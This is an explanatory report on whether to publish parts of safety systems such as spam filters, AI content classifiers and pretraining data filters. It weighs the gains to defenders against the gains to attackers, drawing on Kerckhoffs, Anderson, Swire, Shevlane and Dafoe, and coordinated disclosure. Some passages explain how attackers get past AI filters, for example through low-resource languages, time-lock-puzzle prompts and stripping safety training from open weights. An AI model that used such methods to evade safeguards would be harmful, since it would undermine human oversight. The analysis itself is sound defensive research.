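# Publishing part of a safety system: what openness gives defenders and attackers

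## What a partial release is

In November 2021 the messaging service Signal, which publishes the source code of its apps and server, announced that it would privately write the part of the server that detects and disrupts spam. *Improving first impressions on Signal* (jimio, 2021) explains that spammers would read public code and adjust their tactics to it, whereas encryption should hold even when everyone knows how it works.

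In a partial release, a publisher makes some components of a safety system public and deliberately withholds others. A safety system is a set of software, models, rules and data that together detect or prevent harm or misuse. Examples include spam filters, the classifiers that social platforms run on posts (models that label content, for example as allowed or disallowed), the checks that DNA manufacturers run on incoming orders, and AI tools that look for flaws in software. A company has not made a partial release if its code leaked or if it simply never documented its filter. Some publishers also offer tiered access, in which vetted applicants can get material that the general public cannot, with stricter checks for the more hazardous parts.

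### The parts of a safety system

Publishers can make this choice because a safety system comes apart into pieces, and the pieces differ a great deal in what they reveal.

| Part | What it is | What a reader learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The calls through which other software submits material and gets a verdict back | What data the system receives, and so what it cannot see; little about how it decides |
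| Engine code | The program that applies the rules or runs the model | How the checks run, in what order, and with what bugs; not the rules themselves, if those sit in a separate file |
| Model weights | The numbers that a trained classifier computes with | The classifier's verdict on any input, as often as the reader cares to try |
| Policy | The written rules that a classifier applies | Where the line runs between allowed and disallowed, which honest users need to know too |
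| Thresholds | The scores or counts at which the system acts | How far a person can go before anything happens |
| Training data | The labelled examples behind the model | What the model has seen and, by omission, what it has not |
| Hazard lists | Catalogues of dangerous items, such as DNA sequences of concern | What the defenders regard as dangerous, which may also serve as a guide to it |
| Test results and known failures | Error rates, and attacks that got through | How far to trust the system, and sometimes a working way past it |

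Computer security tools commonly separate the engine from the rules. Falco is an open-source program that watches the requests Linux software makes to the operating system and raises an alarm when a rule matches. It ships with a public default set of about 100 rules. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), researchers ran every default rule for which they had the necessary data against their own stream of recorded events, which was possible only because the rules are separate from the engine. *GAVEL* (2026) applies the same design to AI. Its detector watches the internal activity of a language model, and each model's owner adopts or modifies a set of rules and trains the detector on public or private examples. An organisation using this design can publish the engine and a starter set of rules while each operator keeps its own rules private.

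Published training data can reveal a system's blind spots. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of how transparency affects the security of large language models, gives the example of languages that are scarce in a model's safety training. Harmful requests written in these languages succeed more often, and an attacker who can search the training data can pick the weakest language without trial and error.

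Publishing a model reveals far less than publishing the whole system. In *Blueprints of Trust*, a proposal from the software company Red Hat for documenting AI systems, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) complain that most documentation covers the model and leaves out the servers, caches, data connectors and policy engines around it. Private data may leak from a cache that stores conversations too long, for example, and nobody will find that problem by reading about the model.

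### Kerckhoffs's principle

The best-known rule about which parts to keep secret comes from military cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for ciphers that armies could use in the field. One was that the system should not require secrecy and should do no harm if the enemy obtained it. The modern version, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

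Publishing the algorithm works for encryption because the designer can confine the necessary secrecy to a key, which is a short string of digits. If the key leaks, users can generate another. An organisation that relied on a secret algorithm would have to redesign it after a leak and redistribute it to millions of devices. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier concludes in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* (2002) that a system with fewer secrets is more robust, because losing any one of them can break it.

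The computer scientist Ed Felten made another argument, based on measurement, in a comment on *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from CERIAS, Purdue University's information security centre. Anyone can calculate the odds that an adversary guesses a randomly chosen key. A 128-bit key, for example, has 2^128 possible values, roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros. There is no way to calculate the odds that an adversary works out a secret algorithm, so nobody can say whether the risk is acceptable.

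As Schneier points out, Kerckhoffs's principle requires only that security not depend on the secrecy of the design. People sometimes quote Kerckhoffs as if he had told everyone to publish, but whether to publish is a separate decision that depends on who would read the design.

### Why a detector is different

Knowing how a spam filter works may be enough to evade it, whereas someone who knows how an encryption algorithm works still needs the key to read the messages. If the filter challenges any account that contacts more than fifty strangers in an hour, a spammer who knows this can avoid the challenge by stopping at fifty.

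The operator can treat the rules as the key and publish everything else, but only up to a point. Schneier gives the example of airline security, where the secrets include the screening procedures, the bomb detector settings and the design of the cockpit door. Different groups of people know each of these, exposing any one can break the system, and no mathematical technique can reduce them to a single replaceable string. Detection rules are also harder to replace than a key, because any new key works as well as the old one, while somebody has to discover a new rule that tells spam from ordinary messages equally well.

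Thresholds are the part of a safety system most like a key, because an operator can change a number in seconds. But the number is easy to find. If the limit is between 1 and 1,000 and the attacker can see whether each attempt gets through, the attacker can find it in about ten attempts by halving the range each time. The resources each attempt takes and the chance that somebody notices protect a threshold far more than the number of possible values does.

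A detector also lacks a proof of security. Cryptographers can often show that breaking a scheme would require solving a mathematical problem they believe to be hard. No such argument shows that a filter catches all spam, and one theoretical result suggests that a general guarantee is impossible for filters on language models. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, a message that takes a set amount of computation to open. The model has enough computing time to open it and comply, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, and it concerns models constructed for the purpose, whose behaviour may be contrived, according to the paper. It doesn't show that any filter now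 in use fails. Nor does it support keeping filters secret, because the disguised prompts would get past a fast filter whether or not its owner had published it.

### Security through obscurity

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a defence works. Engineers mostly use the phrase as an insult, and MITRE's *CWE-656*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, shows why. It describes a protection that depends so heavily on obscurity that knowing its algorithms or key data is enough to defeat it. One example is a web application that relies on hidden form fields on the assumption that users won't look at them or change them.

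The same entry says that obscurity can be "one small part of defense in depth". Defence in depth means using several independent safeguards, so that when one fails the others still prevent harm. The CERIAS post goes further, although its author had helped to popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity" in the early 1990s. Secrecy makes attackers do more work and forces them to probe, which can show up in the defender's logs. The author objects to secrecy as the primary protection, because such a defence is brittle. Once the secret is out, little protection is left, and an attacker who discovers it quietly can exploit it for a long time.

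Asking what would happen if a withheld part leaked shows whether a platform relies on keeping it secret. A platform that hides its thresholds but also limits how fast new accounts can send messages, takes reports from users and bans repeat offenders would have problems for a few weeks, but its other defences would still work. If a platform's only defence were a hidden list of forbidden words, a leak would leave it with none.

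### Uplift and dual-use

Uplift is the ability an attacker gains from a publication beyond what they could get without it. Publishing a rule that spammers worked out last year gives them almost no uplift, even if the rule looks sensitive to its owner.

The term is common in the risk policies of AI companies, where it refers to help from a model rather than from a document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one such policy, which sets its limit at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", and objects that the policy never defines how much is material. Companies can measure uplift with a controlled trial, comparing a group that has access with a group that does not. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) turns one version of the comparison into a ratio:

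Efficacy uplift = expected probability of attack success with AI ÷ expected probability of attack success at baseline

For a partial release, uplift is an attack's success rate with the publication, rather than with AI, divided by its success rate without it. The baseline should appear beside this ratio. Attacks that go from 2% to 3% success and from 40% to 60% both have an uplift of 1.5, but the publication adds one success per hundred attempts in the first case and twenty in the second.

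Uplift also depends on who reads the released material, so a single figure for a release hides the differences between readers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that lone actors gain information from AI but still lack laboratory skill, while organised groups can pool people and equipment to turn the same information into a working operation. States may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a small improvement could matter more in their hands.

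Dual-use means useful for both defence and attack. A tool that finds software flaws is dual-use because the software's owner can use it to fix them and an attacker can use it to exploit them. The label fits some parts of a safety system better than others. Engine code is useful to any defender who needs a filter and reveals fairly little to an attacker, while a threshold tuned to one company's traffic is almost useless to other defenders but very useful to that company's attackers. Anyone planning a partial release therefore needs to know how useful each part is to each side, and calling the whole system dual-use leaves that out.

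### The basic case on each side

The first argument for openness is that outsiders can inspect the system. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued in 1975, in a passage reprinted by Shostack + Friends (2005), that if a design doesn't depend on secrecy, many reviewers can examine it without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check that it is good enough. Openness also lets defenders reuse tools, which matters most to those too small to build their own. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in AI, adds that developers who hold their own copy of a safety tool keep control of it when a supplier changes a model unexpectedly. It also quotes the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which reported a general consensus among security specialists that open security tools help defenders more than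 adversaries, many of whom would get the tools anyway. Openness can speed up repair, because outsiders find flaws and report them, usually through coordinated disclosure (telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public). It also allows accountability. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, objected that citizens cannot judge secret anti-terrorism measures taken in their name. All of these benefits assume that somebody examines what is published. Simson Garfinkel, a computer security author, commented under the CERIAS post that public code is safer only if people audit it and get the flaws fixed.

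The case for withholding rests on what an attacker can do with a private copy. Every attempt against a live service uses some of the attacker's resources, and the operator can limit the number of attempts or close the account. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, note that such limits do much to counter attacks that work by querying a model. They do nothing against an attacker who has downloaded the classifier and can test a million variations, then send only the one that works. Publication is also irreversible, whereas an organisation that withholds a component today can still publish it next year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives irreversible spread as a reason to test open models for worst-case misuse before release.

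Sidhpurwala and colleagues, from a company whose business is open-source software, propose a partial release, though they don't call it that. They argue that obscurity failed as a defence for ordinary software, and they would publish a system's design, evaluation methods and general hazards. But they would share filter thresholds, bypass recipes and the prompts that testers used to break the system only through trusted channels.

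### Code, weights and description

"Open" can mean that an organisation has released code, released weights, or described a method in a paper, and these let readers do quite different things.

Most arguments for openness are about publishing code, which people write to be read. If a program has a reproducible build, a user can compile the published source and compare the result, bit by bit, with the program the developer distributes. Users of an online service can't make this comparison because they don't have a copy of the program, so they must trust that the operator runs the published code. When somebody finds a flaw, the fix often takes a few lines, and developers can send it to users through established update channels.

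Weights can be downloaded and run, but they can't be read the way source code can. Zingg and colleagues point out that no clear link connects the numbers to the model's behaviour, and that training the same model twice on the same data generally gives different weights, so an outsider cannot confirm how the published ones were produced. They add that small fixes are unreliable, a thorough one may require retraining from scratch, and no standard channel delivers new versions to people who run the old one offline. Their main worry is general-purpose models, because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the safety training. With a safety classifier, an attacker gains little by breaking a private copy of someone else's filter, but can practise on that copy for as long as the live system behaves like it.

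A description gives readers the idea but leaves them to build the system themselves. A competent defender can adopt the approach, but cannot run it immediately or check that the original system works as reported. Attackers have to do the same work, so releasing only a description is often safe, but it can still help them. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that an attacker who knows how a developer filters training data can craft poisoned examples that get past the filter, even without its code.

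Fenaux and colleagues tested how much one small piece of information about a target could help an attacker. They ran nine attacks across 181 image classifiers, altering pictures too slightly for a person to notice and preparing each attack on a stand-in model instead of the target. The attacker had to guess only whether the target had been hardened against such attacks. On a standard set of small images, a correct guess about an unhardened target lowered its accuracy by at least 49 percentage points more, on average, than a wrong guess did. For hardened targets the difference was at least 4.6 points, and on a larger set of images it was 1.7. Announcing a real defence therefore helps attackers, though in these experiments it helped them much less than admitting to having none.

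## When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Fenaux and colleagues found that an attacker who knows whether a model is hardened can attack it more effectively. Defenders learn from publications too, so whether a release makes people safer depends on which side gains more. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson proved that, in an idealised case, openness in software helps both sides equally and makes no difference in the long run.

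### Why the two effects can cancel

Anderson started from the fact that testers find the obvious bugs first. After ten minutes they might find a bug that causes a failure about once every ten minutes, and after half an hour, with some luck, one that causes a failure every 42 minutes. As they remove bugs, the ones that remain are rarer. In a large program the luck averages out, so, as engineers have long known, a program that should run 100,000 hours between failures needs at least that many hours of testing.

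Suppose that bug *i* causes failures at a rate of Eᵢ per hour. The chance that nobody has hit it after *t* hours is e^(−Eᵢt), so the expected failure rate from all the bugs that remain is

E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt)

Each term shrinks exponentially, but the sum shrinks far more slowly, because the rare bugs account for more and more of the failures as the common ones disappear. Anderson argues that in a large, well-tested program the number of bugs with failure rate ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε. The sum then becomes an integral that takes one line:

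E(t) ≈ ∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K/t

Here K is a constant that depends on how good the code was to begin with. Twice as much testing halves the failure rate.

Now suppose the vendor hides the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. If this slowed only the attackers, they would find flaws at a rate of K/(λt), and secrecy would work just as its supporters hope. But it also slows the people who test the program for the defenders. Their *t* hours of work are worth only t/λ hours, so they leave more bugs behind, and someone who could read the code would find flaws at a rate of λK/t. The attackers can't read it, so they search λ times more slowly:

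(1/λ) × (λK/t) = K/t

The closed program contains more bugs, but each is harder to find, so the attacker succeeds as often as before. Anderson argues that a vendor gains little by letting only its own staff test with the source code, because a few dozen employees do a small share of the total testing once tens of thousands of outside users have the product, even if λ is as large as 100.

### What breaks the symmetry

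Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalled that the theorem caused consternation because people took it as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. It is more useful as a test of arguments that openness helps one side, since anyone making such an argument has to say which of the theorem's assumptions fails. The 2002 paper describes many that might.

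| Assumption | How it can fail | Who gains from openness |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides use new knowledge equally fast | After a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search public code for places where it works; checking a closed program takes much longer | Whichever side searches first |
| Vendors fix what testers find | IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them; another vendor spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame | Attackers, unless publicity forces a fix |
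| People test at random | An enemy government can concentrate on one dull component, such as smartcard drivers, that volunteers ignore | Attackers |
| Users put in the same effort either way | People may report more bugs to a cooperative project, or leave the work to others | Either side |
| The code is equally good either way | Programmers may write simpler code when strangers will read it | Defenders |

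Researchers began to give vendors a deadline before publishing partly because vendors were failing to fix bugs. Anderson already saw opinion moving that way in 2002, because without the threat of disclosure "little may get done".

The number of rare bugs also matters. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. Together they cause one failure every thousand hours, so an attacker needs about a thousand hours to find a bug. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about a thousand of them, and the chance that these include the attacker's is about 0.1%. Openness makes this worse. If it made every bug ten times easier to find, the attacker would need only a hundred hours, while the defender's million hours would still remove just 1% of the bugs.

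For the safety systems in this report, the most doubtful assumption is that finding a flaw leads to its removal. When a tester finds a coding error in a program, a developer can usually correct it without hurting anyone. When a tester finds that a spam filter misses short, friendly messages from new accounts, the operator may be unable to block them without also blocking honest newcomers. Openness then speeds up the search for evasions more than it speeds up repair. The model extends easily to this case. If publication makes attackers *a* times as fast and defenders *d* times as fast, the rate of successful attack becomes

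(a/d) × K/t

and the two effects cancel only when a = d.

### First attacks and repeated attacks

In Anderson's model, an attack is a search for bugs. The law professor Peter Swire asked a broader question in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), which also covers physical and military defences. He wanted to know how the computer security maxim "there is no security through obscurity" and the military maxim "loose lips sink ships" could both be right.

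Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on how often attackers can try. A hidden minefield works very well against the first column of soldiers to cross it. The survivors know where some of the mines are, and if they tell the next column, the minefield works less well. In Swire's model, a hidden defence loses its value faster when attacks are frequent, when attackers learn a lot from each one and when they share what they learn. It keeps its value longer when defenders can change it between attacks. An army has little to gain by publishing its minefields, because outsiders are unlikely to improve them. Software developers have more to gain, because attackers can probe the same program repeatedly, which makes its flaws hard to keep secret, and outside programmers can help to fix them.

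Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the model "semi-mathematical" because Swire ranks the factors as high or low, without numbers. One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. To see why L matters so much, suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of revealing the secret, and attackers share what they find. The secret then has a 97% chance of surviving three attempts, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand.

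A spam filter faces repeated attacks of this kind. Spammers send millions of messages, can often see which ones arrive, and sell each other advice, so a secret rule won't last long unless the operator keeps changing it or makes each attempt less informative. For example, the operator can wait a few days before banning an account so that the spammer can't tell which message caused the ban. Covert surveillance is at the other extreme. Its targets learn almost nothing from each intercepted call, and in Swire's model secrecy helps the eavesdropper a great deal.

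Critics objected as soon as Swire circulated the paper. The security researcher Dave Aitel rejected its claim that there is "no logical or necessary difference between cybersecurity and physical security". He pointed out that people notice when somebody steals a chair but may not know that somebody broke into their computer. This especially weakens the part of the model in which defenders change a defence after an attack, since they can't respond to an attack they never saw. A secret filter rule may be useless for months before its owner finds out.

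David Byrden made a different objection in a letter that Farber (2004) forwarded to a mailing list. Swire's abstract treated disclosure as if it covered every detail, and Byrden replied that nobody who favours disclosure wants to publish everything. His argument supports partial release. Swire's questions still apply, but a publisher has to ask them about each component separately.

Swire's later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes secrecy meant to protect users from secrecy meant to protect a firm against its rivals. A company may keep its filter private for both reasons, but it will usually prefer to talk about protecting users.

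### Who already knows, and who can fix it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text, and held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security to argue for immediate publication. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned that lessons about software flaws might not apply to AI research, and listed the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

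| Factor | Publication looks better when |
|---|---|
| **Attackers** | |
| Independent discovery | Attackers could work it out for themselves |
| Sharing between attackers | What one attacker knows soon reaches the others anyway |
| Ability to absorb it | Few attackers would read or understand it |
| Sufficiency | An attack would still need much more than the publication contains |
| Transferability | Knowing how the defence works doesn't help anyone get round it |
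| **Defenders** | |
| Existing knowledge | Defenders did not already have the insight, or did not know of the danger |
| Ability to absorb it | Defenders can understand and apply it |
| People looking for a fix | Publication would bring in many more |
| Availability of a fix | A small change removes the weakness, or defenders can detect the attack |
| Spreading the fix | One organisation can apply it centrally, or users will readily adopt it |

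Researchers often justify publishing by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision, because every group in a field could use the same excuse. They want researchers to ask themselves what decision they would like the whole field to adopt.

A publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe place these people in a "Goldilocks zone", which differs for each component of a release. A scientific insight helps strong groups that had nearly reached it. Code helps weaker groups, since strong ones could write it themselves from the paper, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Releasing the paper but withholding the weights therefore slows down poorly funded attackers more than expert ones.

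Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. The case for publishing is weaker for locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, building by building. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

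Shevlane and Dafoe think that much AI research is closer to locks than to software. AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. Detectors might help, but attackers can train against them. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a generator of fake news, found that once its detector had screened out the articles it could recognise, the rest were harder to catch unless the team retrained the detector on them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. They add that in some cases the defenders will be large technology companies, which are the most likely to reach the same insight without the publication. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research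 harms security in a significant fraction of cases, leaving aside the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories.

People who had released text generators disagreed. Rowan Zellers, of the Grover team, argued that malicious actors could easily build their own model and that defenders need to study the attack. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, said that researchers need access to such tools to guard against them. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, reproduced GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. If they are right, withholding a model delays only the attackers who can't reproduce it, and also denies it to every defender who can't. A small forum or a university laboratory, unlike Facebook, can't build its own detector.

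Shevlane and Dafoe answer that we should count all attackers, including the many with less talent and computing power than a state. The Brown replication partly supports them, since two computer science students could do it but an ordinary fraudster might not be able to.

For safety systems, some of these factors favor publication and others weigh against it. The company that runs a filter can often change it centrally within hours, so fixing a weakness requires much less change across society than it did for synthetic voices. But attackers can also readily use what is published, because knowing how a detector works helps people evade it.

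### A worked example

In the extended formula, the effect of publication depends heavily on what attackers already know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a filter's design makes attackers 4 times as fast at finding ways through and defenders 2 times as fast at closing them. If no attacker had the knowledge before, attacks succeed 4/2 = 2 times as often after publication.

Now suppose that 75% of the attackers already knew the design, perhaps because a former employee sold it. Before publication, they worked at speed 4 and the rest at speed 1, so the average was 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25. The defenders didn't know the design and worked at speed 1, so the rate was 3.25 / 1 = 3.25. Publication brings the remaining attackers up to speed 4, but it also doubles the defenders' speed, so the rate falls to 4 / 2 = 2.

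| Invented case | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker knew | 1/1 = 1 | 4/2 = 2 |
| 75% of attackers knew | 3.25/1 = 3.25 | 4/2 = 2 |
| 75% of attackers knew, and so did all defenders | 3.25/2 ≈ 1.6 | 4/2 = 2 |
| 75% of attackers knew, but no fix exists | 3.25/1 = 3.25 | 4/1 = 4 |

At these speeds, publication helps defenders more than attackers once over a third of the attackers have the knowledge. If publication sped up both sides equally, as Anderson assumed, it would help defenders more as soon as any attacker knew something that the defenders did not. The last two rows show that a leak alone doesn't justify publication, because the defenders must also learn something new from the publication and be able to act on it.

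How much attackers already know is the most important thing to estimate, and usually the hardest, because attackers don't reveal it. Two publishers who agree about everything else can reach opposite decisions if one believes spammers have already figured out what would be published and the other believes they haven't.

### The cost of announcing a defence

In November 2025, Fenaux and colleagues quantified the effect of one very small disclosure, whether the defender is running a hardened model. They used the results of their image experiments to set up a game in which the defender chooses whether to run a hardened model and the attacker chooses whether to prepare the attack on a hardened stand-in. In the secret version, both choose at the same time (a Nash game). In the transparent version, the defender chooses first and announces the choice, and the attacker responds (a Stackelberg game).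 The difference in the defender's error rate between the two versions measures how much transparency hurts the defender.

For an attack named VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the target's error rates were:

| | Unhardened target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prepared on an unhardened stand-in | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Attack prepared on a hardened stand-in | 34.84% | 36.41% |

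A defender who has to announce the choice does best with the hardened model, which gives an error rate of 36.41%, compared with 58.16% for the unhardened one. A defender who can keep the choice secret can do slightly better by running the unhardened model 21.53% of the time. The attacker then can't be sure which stand-in to use, and the error rate is 36.07% whichever one the attacker picks, 0.34 percentage points lower than when the choice is announced.

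Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for nine attacks on both ImageNet and CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten categories. Transparency hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. But a real attacker would choose the best of the nine attacks, and when the researchers allowed this, the defender's disadvantage fell to zero on CIFAR10 and to 0.18 points on ImageNet.

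These effects are small, and few companies would leave a model unprotected a fifth of the time to gain a third of a percentage point. In the VNI-FGSM example, bluffing with an unhardened model works only because hardened models make more mistakes on ordinary ImageNet pictures, 28.3% against 24.2% for unhardened ones. The attack itself does more damage to an unhardened model whichever stand-in the attacker uses.

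The game also has no way for openness to help the defender, such as an outsider reading the announcement and suggesting a better defence. In this model, transparency can only hurt the defender or make no difference. Fenaux and colleagues see their result as a sign of a wider conflict between transparency and security, and it's reasonable to expect that publishing weights or detection rules would hurt the defender more than revealing one yes-or-no fact. But they did not test that, and their figures can't be used to determine whether a release is worthwhile on balance.

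### A safeguard that needs less secrecy

Some safeguards lose much less effectiveness when attackers read about them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, studies one for language models with open weights. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, and a little more training removes the refusals. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to keep the model from learning it by filtering the training data.

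The researchers worked with facts about biology that are harmless in themselves but stand in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers on these topics, then searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of them. The stricter version of the filter removed all of these documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training stage and 9.36% of a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to restore some of the flagged documents in the final stage. Even a version that used the classifier in both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

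O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words), keeping everything the same except the filtering. On a multiple-choice test of the unwanted knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%, where guessing would give 25%. On a harder version that did not show the possible answers side by side, they scored 36.3% and 24.4%, so the filtered model did no better than chance. Filtering barely changed the average score on four tests of general ability, which was 56.1% without it and 55.5% with it.

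The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific papers. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. For comparison, the researchers tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing when a dangerous topic comes up. This protection failed quickly under further training, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

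Secrecy matters less here because an attacker can't restore a finished model's missing knowledge just by reading the code. A spammer who reads a filter's rules can evade them the same day, but someone who reads the Deep Ignorance code and learns what kind of document was left out of training still has to collect such documents and train the model on them. Publication could, however, help someone poison a future training set.

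The team could therefore publish a great deal. It released its code for filtering and evaluation and, according to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page, 18 models, many with snapshots from different stages of training. But O'Brien and colleagues say that "in an abundance of caution" they did not release their "dataset of filtered pretraining data", which apparently means the documents that the filter removed. Their paper includes a random sample of 100 blocklist terms. The labelled scientific papers used to build the filter came from another research group, which makes them available to people who register.

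EleutherAI says it could be "relatively transparent" about *Deep Ignorance* because it filtered for knowledge that stood in for real weapons knowledge. A developer who filtered for the real thing would have a much more sensitive blocklist, since anyone seeking that knowledge could use a good blocklist to learn what to look for. The safeguard would be just as hard to undo, but the developer would have more reason to withhold the materials used to build it.

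The researchers themselves found a large gap in filtering. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models then did nearly as well as the unfiltered one, because they could read the facts they had not memorised. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood further training combined with the supplied text. Filtering also seems to do little against bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as abusive language. EleutherAI promises only "resistance", which it hopes is enough against attackers who have little data.

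Kyle O'Brien, one of the two lead authors, now worries that the paper was too optimistic and that companies treat filtering as a complete solution (O'Brien, 2026). In a 2025 footnote, the team had argued that an attacker who could give a model dangerous documents could also read them without its help, so the model would add little. O'Brien now considers this a mistake that came from thinking of models as chatbots. He writes that he knows how to program and still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. If the same is true of biology, an attacker with the right papers and a capable model can do far more than one with the papers alone. A filter that only keeps those papers out of the training data would then protect less with each new generation of models.

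## How software flaws came to be published after a delay

Security researchers and software companies argued for years before they compromised on coordinated disclosure, which was once called "responsible disclosure". It is the closest thing computer security has to a settled rule about withholding information. OpenAI cited it under the older name when it held back GPT-2, although Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that it suits AI research.

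### From secrecy to deadlines

For a long time, a researcher who found a flaw would report it to the vendor (the company that made the software), which decided when to fix it and whether to tell anyone. Some vendors took so long that in the 1990s frustrated researchers began to post flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, often with an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to attack). This became known as full disclosure. It let users protect themselves and embarrassed vendors into acting, but it also let attackers start attacking immediately.

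The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports of software flaws to vendors. In October 2000, it announced on Bugtraq that it would publish each flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the vendor had a patch (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*).

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still limits the delay to 45 days. According to the policy, a shorter deadline wouldn't produce faster patches, because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. Keeping unfixed flaws secret wouldn't work either, because researchers who see no responsible way to publish "often feel they have no choice" and publish to force the vendor to act.

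For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when flaws would be published. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software, recalls that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Project Zero now gives vendors a 90-day deadline. A slow fix does harm mainly when attackers already know about the flaw, and Google (2015) argued that skilled attackers often do, because attackers invest considerably more in looking for flaws than defenders do.

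Most deadlines now fall between 45 and 90 days. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* advises vendors and researchers to treat the deadline as the start of a negotiation. Project Zero is stricter and made exceptions for only 10 of 2,103 flaws. In one exception, it allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which are flaws in the design of processors.

| Situation | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero |
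|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaw | Publishes after 45 days | Publishes 30 days after the patch, if the patch arrives within 90 days |
| No patch by the deadline | Publishes anyway | Publishes on day 90 |
| Patch almost ready | Negotiates | May allow 14 more days |
| Attackers already using the flaw | Will probably publish sooner | Cuts the 90 days to 7 |
| Fix requires a change to a standard | Allows longer | Has no general exception |

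### One flaw from report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed picture can crash the image software supplied with a phone chip, and that an attacker could use the crash to take over the phone. She sends the chip maker a private report. If she needs help, she can ask CERT/CC to coordinate. Its staff check the report and may turn it down if the flaw is minor or they lack time. If they accept it, the 45-day wait before publication usually starts when they first try to contact the chip maker, so the chip maker can't delay publication by not replying.

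The chip maker then writes and tests a patch. Phone companies that use the chip also need the patch, so CERT/CC tries to get it to them privately before publication. The flaw also receives a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of known flaws. The researcher and the chip maker usually see a draft of the advisory one or two weeks ahead. On the agreed day they publish the final version, which describes the flaw and how users can get the patch.

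Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives users 30 days to install a patch before the team publishes the technical details of the flaw. If the vendor releases a patch 47 days after being told of the flaw, the team publishes the details on day 77.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also run a trial in which it names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers" and hoped it would reach companies like the phone makers in this example, who may not know that their supplier has a fix they need to pass on.

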